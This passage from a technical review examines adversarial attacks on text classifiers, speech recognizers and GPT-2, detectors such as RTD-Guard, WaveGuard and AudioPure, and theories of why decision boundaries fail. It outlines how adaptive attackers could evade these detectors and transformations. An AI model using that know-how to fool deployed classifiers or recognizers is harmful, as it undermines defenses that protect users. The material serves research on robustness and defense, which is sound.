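The reported improvement in accuracy is doubtful too. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, but the older results appear to count all texts. Multiplying the new figures by the classifier's accuracy before the attack makes them comparable with the older ones. The table gives accuracy under PSO on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics.

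| Network and collection | Growth-bound matrix | With curvature, as reported | With curvature, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

Measured this way, the curvature penalty made every result worse. It lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 90.2% to 79.4% on IMDB and from 72.8% to 63.3% on Yahoo! Answers, and this drop accounts for much of the loss.

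### Detecting replaced words

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognize altered texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use part of a language model called ELECTRA. During its training, one network replaces about 15% of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and another learns to tell which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training:

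1. Estimate how likely each word is to be a replacement.
2. Mask the five most suspicious words.
3. Run the classifier on the text before and after masking.
4. Square the change in the probability of the label it originally chose. Report an attack if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

The method relies on altered texts lying close to the decision boundary. Masking the attacker's words should then restore the original label, while masking a few odd words in an ordinary text should make little difference.

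In one news article about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier then labeled the article world news instead of technology, giving world news a probability of 0.54. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious words, the classifier gave technology a probability of 0.96, which left at most 0.04 for world news. The probability of world news had therefore dropped by at least 0.50, so the score was at least $0.50^2=0.25$, well above the threshold.

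Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on texts that four attacks had altered to fool BERT. With its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the altered ones. A detector that flags high-perplexity text caught 69.5% of the AG News articles altered by TextFooler but only 23.0% of those altered by BAE, because BAE's substitutes fit their context better. RTD-Guard caught 97.5% and 98.1%, respectively.

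RTD-Guard did better than GradMask, which uses the classifier's gradients to decide which words to mask. In an ordinary review, the words with large gradients often carry the reviewer's opinion, so masking several causes false alarms. RTD-Guard looks for words that don't fit the context, which usually matter less to the label.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is still high when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 reviews are altered and the detector catches 98 of them, it also flags 990 ordinary reviews. Only about one alarm in eleven is real. A site could send flagged reviews to a moderator, but it could hardly delete them automatically.

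Zhu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. Their attacker can query the classifier but ignores the detector, and all the altered texts came from attacks on undefended BERT. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could download ELECTRA and reject any substitution it flagged. The attacker could also spread the changes over more than five words, or keep substituting words after the label flips so that masking has less effect. Tonni and colleagues have already shown that TextFooler can use a predictor of human suspicion as a constraint, and a detector could be used the same way.

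### Checking whether a transcript is stable

Many defenses for recognizers rely on the fact that slight changes to a recording can stop targeted noise from working. *WaveGuard* describes a system that makes such a change, for example by resampling the recording or rounding its samples more coarsely, and transcribes both versions. The two transcripts should be nearly the same for ordinary speech. If the change disables the noise, the transcripts will differ, and the system can reject the recording.

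An adaptive attacker can require the noise to work in both versions. If $T_1,\dots,T_m$ are the possible transformations and $t$ is the target sentence, the attacker minimizes

$$\ell(x+\delta,t)+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ell\big(T_k(x+\delta),t\big).$$

Carlini and Wagner's attack also survived random noise and MP3 compression, though it needed a louder perturbation. Such transformations can therefore force an attacker to make the perturbation louder, but they don't necessarily stop the attack.

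Another test compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Suppose a recognizer transcribes the full recording as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The program then transcribes only the first half. In natural speech, the result should match the beginning of the full transcript. Noise computed for the full recording may depend on sound from both halves, so the first half alone may instead produce some of the words the speaker said.

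To get past this test, an attacker can also search for noise that makes the first half of the recording produce the first half of the target. Choosing the cutting point at random makes this search harder, but the attacker can average over cutting points, so the basic weakness remains.

Some attacks may pass this check without being adapted to it. The prefix in *Muting Whisper* comes before the speech, so it is still there when the program cuts off the end. Both transcripts would be empty and so agree. A prefix that inserts a phrase would insert it at the start of both transcripts.

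### Voting on transcripts and purifying the sound

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a recording and combines the recognizer's transcripts. Voting on complete sentences is impractical because noisy copies often produce slightly different transcripts. Olivier and Raj adapted the method to transcripts in 2021. The general solution is to line up the transcripts word by word and vote on each position. In an invented example, "turn on a light", "turn off the light" and "burn on the light" combine into "turn on the light", which matches none of them.

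Purification is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation from the input. AudioPure does this with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noisy sound into clean sound in many small steps. AudioPure first adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then runs the model to recover the speech. Too little random noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also destroys details of the speech.

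An adaptive attacker can include the voting or purification in the search and average over the defense's random choices. The randomness makes each gradient less reliable, but the attacker can compensate by using more copies. Running a diffusion model at every step also makes the search much slower.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares these defenses on the small version of Whisper. The table gives word error rates on English speech, so lower is better. PGD is a standard gradient attack, and VMI-FGSM is one designed to transfer between models. PVP Vote is a voting defense, apparently based on randomized smoothing.

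| Defense | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | *Muting Whisper* prefix | Altered speech features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

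Most of the defenses nearly eliminate the effect of PGD and the prefix, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered recordings. Voting does much worse. None of the attacks was adaptive, because all the altered recordings came from a search on undefended Whisper. The low error rates may therefore mean only that the attacks were not designed to beat the defenses.

High error rates are stronger evidence, since these attacks succeeded without any knowledge of the defense. Every defense left an error rate of at least 57% against the paper's own attack, shown in the last column. Adversarial training teaches Whisper to ignore added noise, and purification restores sound that resembles natural speech. The altered recordings already resemble natural speech, which may be why these defenses help so little.

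The AudioPure results for Mandarin are harder to interpret. The defense raised the character error rate on clean recordings from 6.3% to 27.7%, but recordings with the *Muting Whisper* prefix had an error rate of only 6.0%. An attack should not improve transcription, so one of these figures may be wrong.

### Why proofs about faint noise don't cover masked noise

Randomized smoothing can also provide certificates for sound. The standard result applies to a choice between two answers. Suppose the defense adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives the right answer. No perturbation can change the majority answer as long as

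$$\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The left side depends only on the total energy of the perturbation.

The defense adds random noise with an energy of about $160{,}000\,\sigma^2$ to a ten-second recording with 160,000 samples. If 99.9% of the noisy copies give the right answer, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 3.09, so the proof covers perturbations with an energy of up to $9.5\sigma^2$, about 42 dB fainter than the added noise.

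| Signal-to-noise ratio of the defense's noise | Faintness required for a certificate |
|---|---|
| 20 dB | at least 62 dB |
| 0 dB | at least 42 dB |
| −22 dB | at least 20 dB |

The masked attacks by Schönherr and colleagues had average signal-to-noise ratios of about 18 to 22 dB. To certify a recognizer against such noise, a defense would have to add random noise with about 170 times the energy of the speech. Whisper's small version got 52% of the words wrong when random noise had the same energy as the speech, so it could not produce a useful transcript at 170 times that level.

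A limit on total energy also does not account for masking. A proof covering all noise as strong as a masked attack would have to include noise that listeners easily hear, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden would never use.

Two recordings can sound the same when the difference between them has more energy than either recording. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns its waveform upside down. Subtracting one version from the other leaves a tone with four times the original energy, but a listener hears no change. Attacks that rebuild speech instead of adding noise can also make large numerical changes to a recording that listeners may not hear.

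## What do the attacks reveal about decision boundaries?

A successful attack shows that a decision boundary passes close to an ordinary review or recording, at least in one direction. Researchers disagree about why. The model may respond almost linearly to its input, it may rely on patterns that people don't use, or the altered input may be unlike anything in its training data. All three explanations can be partly true. Most of the supporting experiments used images, so the explanations may not apply to text and speech.

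### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so changing each input number by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$.

Suppose a linear model decides whether a one-second clip contains "yes" or "no". The clip has 16,000 samples, and every weight has a magnitude of 0.0005. Changing each sample by one unit toward "no", on a scale that runs past 32,000, shifts the score by $16{,}000\times0.0005=8$. If "yes" was ahead by 4 (98% probability), it is now behind by 4 (2% probability). If the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is only $\sqrt{16{,}000}\times0.0005\approx0.06$.

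An attacker can shift the model's output further when the input is longer, provided that the weights don't shrink as the input grows. If doubling the length halved the average weight, the shift would stay the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers often build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. One step along the sign of the gradient made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits.

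If this explanation is right, a single gradient step should often be enough to produce an adversarial example, and going further in the same direction should produce more. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) contrasts the view that adversarial examples occupy contiguous regions with the earlier belief that they sit in fine pockets.

The explanation has a problem if taken literally. Many networks divide their input space into pieces, and the output is exactly linear within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different pieces, and that the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so the response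 across many pieces can still be close to linear.

### Patterns that people do not use

The linear explanation describes how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why a model learns those particular weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights reflect real patterns in the data. A feature here is any number computed from the input. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input:

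$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_\delta\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between useful features that are robust and those that aren't. In an invented example, a strong feature averages +10 for positive inputs and −10 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A faint feature averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The faint feature alone gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 84% for the strong one, so relying on it makes a classifier more accurate. But for an average positive input, an attacker who can shift each feature by 2 can move the faint one from +1 to −1, the average for negative inputs, while the strong one falls only from +10 to +8.

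Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabeled, with dogs labeled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

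| Labels in the training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% |
| Random new class for each altered image | 63.3% |
| Same new class for all altered images of a class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most striking because a network that had learned from the visible objects would have been wrong almost every time, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

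This could also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn some of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabeled images. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

People may not be completely blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance on most of them. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that useful features aren't the only cause, citing Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful.

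### Inputs unlike the training data

Goodfellow and colleagues compare classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade with nothing behind it, because they work on naturally occurring inputs but fail on inputs that are improbable under the training data. Training constrains a model's output only where there are examples, so elsewhere the decision boundary can run almost anywhere.

Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole problem, because training on a wider range of inputs does not solve it. In the same paper, a network trained on digits with random noise had an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4% under attack, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Whisper's broad training likewise helped it much more against random noise than against optimized noise. Training on random noise makes inputs less unfamiliar in general,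 but the noise almost never points toward the boundary, so the model learns little about the direction an attacker would choose.

### One step toward a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner tested the linear explanation on DeepSpeech. They measured the loss for a chosen sentence along two directions from the original recording, covering the same distance in each. One direction was the sign of the gradient, and the other led to an adversarial example that their full search had already found.

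Near the recording, the gradient direction lowered the loss faster, but the improvement soon stopped. The other direction lowered it more slowly at first but eventually brought it below 10, where the transcript was correct. A straight line to the target therefore exists, but the search can't find it from the gradient at the starting point. It has to keep recomputing the gradient, so it follows a curved path. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to how the spectral features are calculated and to the recurrent network, which applies its nonlinear steps repeatedly.

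They conclude that linearity does not hold for audio, but call the evidence preliminary. However, Goodfellow and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success in their image experiments, and a single step also worked on DeepSpeech when any wrong transcript was acceptable. The difference may therefore depend more on the attacker's goal than on the type of data. A linear estimate is a good guide for leaving the region of the correct transcript, but a poor one for reaching a particular region farther away.

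Untargeted attacks on other recognizers fit this reading. On Whisper, the gap between random and optimized noise was fairly close to a linear estimate. A single universal perturbation can also disrupt the transcription of most recordings, so many recordings must share directions in which the recognizer is easy to disturb. Targeted noise made for one recognizer rarely works on another, which suggests that it depends more on details of that network than on features that all recognizers learn.

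Faint random noise undoes Carlini and Wagner's basic attack but can leave the transcripts of ordinary speech unchanged. This suggests that the region of audio transcribed as the chosen sentence is small, at least around the example the attack found. One reason may be that every character must survive the noise. If noise had a 2% chance of spoiling each of 50 characters independently, the whole sentence would survive only $0.98^{50}\approx36\%$ of the time.

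But the attack is also designed to find the quietest perturbation that works, so it stops just inside the region. Louder perturbations can survive random noise, so the fragility of the quietest examples doesn't prove that the whole region is a small pocket.

### What the gradient predicts about words

Swapping a word makes a large jump in embedding space, yet the gradient estimate used by Xu and colleagues led to most of the single-word swaps that a complete search found to change the classifier's label. This is good evidence that the gradient ranks words well, but weaker evidence that the classifier's output changes linearly, because the program checked promising swaps on the real classifier before counting them.

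The gradient estimate is much less reliable for predicting the effect of one particular swap. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of HotFlip on GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. For each position, the program used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tried each one, and kept the most damaging. The average loss rose to 8.91 when the shortlist contained only the top-ranked token, and to 11.65 when it contained 100 tokens. The gradient could identify a tiny part of the vocabulary that contained very damaging tokens, but the top-ranked token was often not the most damaging one.

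Some words, such as "online" in business news, flip the classifier's label for many different sentences. The feature explanation accounts for this easily, because "online" is a real clue to the topic, but the classifier gives it more weight than a person would. People can see this clue and understand why it matters, unlike the faint patterns in photographs.

A linear classifier would behave the same way, since a word would push the score in the same direction wherever it appeared. The finding therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Ilyas and colleagues ran their relabeling experiment only on images, but repeating it with text could distinguish between them. This would mean training a new classifier only on altered reviews with the wrong labels, then testing it on ordinary reviews.

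### What word swaps do inside GPT-2

Chan and colleagues also tested HotFlip on passages from Wikipedia, allowing it to change up to 30% of the tokens. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions, so any difference comes from the choice of token rather than from where or how often the text changed.

The table gives the average loss and the corresponding probability. The synonym row comes from a separate test that replaced words with random WordNet synonyms.

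| Text given to GPT-2 | Average loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.92 | 1 in 50 |
| 30% random synonyms | 5.43 | 1 in 230 |
| Random tokens at the attacked positions | 8.52 | 1 in 5,000 |
| HotFlip | 11.03 | 1 in 62,000 |

HotFlip made GPT-2 perform worse than a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. It also did more damage than the matched random swaps in three larger versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models.

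The loss exaggerates how badly the attack disrupts GPT-2, because it seems to include the swapped tokens themselves. A token that doesn't fit the context is hard to predict, so inserting it raises the loss even if GPT-2 handles the rest of the text normally. The text GPT-2 wrote next is a fairer measure. On a scale from 0 (no change from its normal output) to 1 (a completely different text), HotFlip scored 0.64 and the random swaps scored 0.57, a much smaller difference than in the loss.

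Chan and colleagues then looked at the vectors that GPT-2 computes in each layer. They used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale. HotFlip left the vectors less similar to those for the unaltered text than the random swaps did. It also caused a larger rise in their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors effectively vary. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from a vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the estimate for $N$ vectors is

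$$d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

In many dimensions, the two distances tend to be almost equal, which makes the logarithms small and $d$ large.

These results fit the idea that attacks push a model into unfamiliar internal states, and that a well-chosen swap pushes it farther than a random one. They don't show that unfamiliarity causes the errors. HotFlip selects swaps for their effect on the output, so it is likely to favor swaps that also cause large internal changes. The swaps also don't preserve meaning, and predicting the next token is a different task from classifying a review.

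Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism that could produce such internal changes. A network often has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This is called superposition. If an attacker raises each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, a target feature appears to rise by

$$\sum_i\delta_i\,\langle v_{\text{target}},v_i\rangle,$$

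where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Raising 50 features by 0.1 each, with an overlap of 0.1, raises the target by 0.5. The network can learn to ignore the small interference that ordinary inputs cause, but not a sum that an attacker has built up deliberately. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of audio samples.

Gorton and Lewis tested small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers. More superposition generally made a network easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features. In a real image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly and couldn't change it. They didn't test text or speech, and they say the field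 has no consensus on what causes adversarial examples.

### Rare words and rare pairs

If classifiers fail on unfamiliar text, successful attacks should tend to introduce rare words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that successful attacks do tend to introduce rare words, but that random synonym swaps do too. The table gives the results for a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, calculated from the average log of each word's frequency in the training data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the original test reviews was 93.4%.

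| Substitution | How many times rarer the new word is | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 67 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging synonym of a random word | 55 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 16 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 12 | 41.0% |

The first two rows differ only in how the program chooses the synonym. The new words are about equally rare in both rows, but the damage is far greater when the program picks the synonym by its effect on the classifier, so rarity alone can't explain the flips. Random synonyms are rare because a review consists mostly of common words, while a dictionary lists common and rare synonyms side by side.

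Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. This made the attacks much weaker, but it isn't clear whether that was because of word frequency or because there were fewer substitutes to choose from.

A common word can still appear in an unfamiliar combination. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore counted sequences of words as well as single words. For a text with $L$ words, they averaged how often each sequence of $n$ words occurs in the training data:

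$$\Phi_n(x)=\frac{1}{L-n+1}\sum_i\text{count}(x_i,\dots,x_{i+n-1}).$$

In one review, an attack changed "will be impressed by" to "will be stunning by". "Stunning" appears 22 times in the training data and "impressed" 6 times, but the word pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never appear there. Across six attacks and three kinds of classifier, 93.5% of the altered texts had a lower average training-data frequency for word pairs than the originals, and 91.3% had a lower average for single words. Without the same figures for random synonyms, these percentages are weak evidence of what makes an attack succeed.

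Two other experiments, both by Lu and colleagues, are more informative. In the first, they made random word swaps, some that lowered the average frequency of a text's word sequences and others that raised it. Classifiers did worse on the texts with rarer sequences than on the originals, but about as well on the texts with more common ones. In the second, they trained classifiers on altered texts, using either word-pair frequency or the gradient to guide the changes. The table gives these classifiers' average accuracy under three attacks.

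| Training | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Guided by the gradient | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Guided by word-pair frequency | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Frequency worked almost exactly as well as the gradient, although it doesn't depend on the classifier. This is the best support from text for the idea that boundaries are unreliable where training examples are scarce. Some of the gain may have another cause, because both methods train the classifier on many more synonyms than usual, and the attacks drew on the same synonym lists.

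### Edits that should change the answer

A boundary in the wrong place can also make a model ignore changes that matter, an error known as excessive invariance. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, looked for this error by editing test examples so that the correct answer changed. In one film review, they changed "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious" and made a few similar edits, which turned a negative opinion into a positive one. The researchers wrote the edits without checking how a model responded to them.

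If the model gets the original right, there are four possible outcomes, where $f$ is its answer to the edited text:

| | A person's answer stays the same | A person's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's answer changes** | adversarial example: $f$ is wrong | $f$ is right |
| **The model's answer stays the same** | $f$ is right | excessive invariance: $f$ is wrong |

BERT classified 93.8% of the original IMDB reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the 488 versions edited to reverse the opinion. People scored about 94% on both. BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two sets add up to about 22%, nearly the same as the share of pairs with an error, so it rarely got both versions wrong. In roughly one pair out of five, it got exactly one version right, which means it gave both the same label even though their correct labels are opposite.

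BERT can therefore be too sensitive to some words and not sensitive enough to others. A classifier that adds up clues would make both errors. One misleading synonym could change a close decision, while in a long review the unedited words could outweigh the few that reverse the review's verdict. Gardner and colleagues blame gaps in the data. If the training and test sets lack the same kinds of examples, a simple boundary can score well without matching the one people use.

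The two error rates aren't comparable, because an attack searches for the worst change, while the researchers wrote their edits without trying to make the classifier fail. But a defense can lower one rate while raising the other. For example, a classifier that gave every review the same label would be immune to synonym attacks on the reviews it got right, but it would mislabel one version of every pair in a contrast set.

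### When the model is right to change its answer

A bad substitute can change the sentiment of a supposed adversarial example, so that the model's new label is correct. Mozes and colleagues give the example "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classified as positive with 99.9% confidence. After the PWWS attack replaced "smart sweet" with "impertinent odoriferous", RoBERTa classified it as negative with 56.3% confidence. The new words are rare, but they are also unflattering, and a reader might well hesitate too, so the flip is poor evidence that rare words confuse the classifier.

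The success of the gradient estimate doesn't depend on whether the substitutes are valid, because it only concerns how the classifier's output responds to a word. The same is true of the internal changes in GPT-2. But concluding that a boundary is in the wrong place requires knowing that a person would still give the original answer. The speech attacks provide stronger evidence of a misplaced boundary, since people in listening tests usually still heard the original words.

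The frequency results are especially hard to interpret because many of the substitutes are synonyms in the wrong sense, as in Chiang and Lee's example "I highly urge it". The pair "highly urge" is rare because the substitution is wrong. A low word-pair frequency can therefore mean either that a correct sentence is unfamiliar to the classifier or that the sentence no longer makes sense. To tell these apart, researchers would need substitutes that people had accepted in context, some forming common word pairs and others rare ones. If the rare pairs still caused more errors, unfamiliarity would be the more likely cause.
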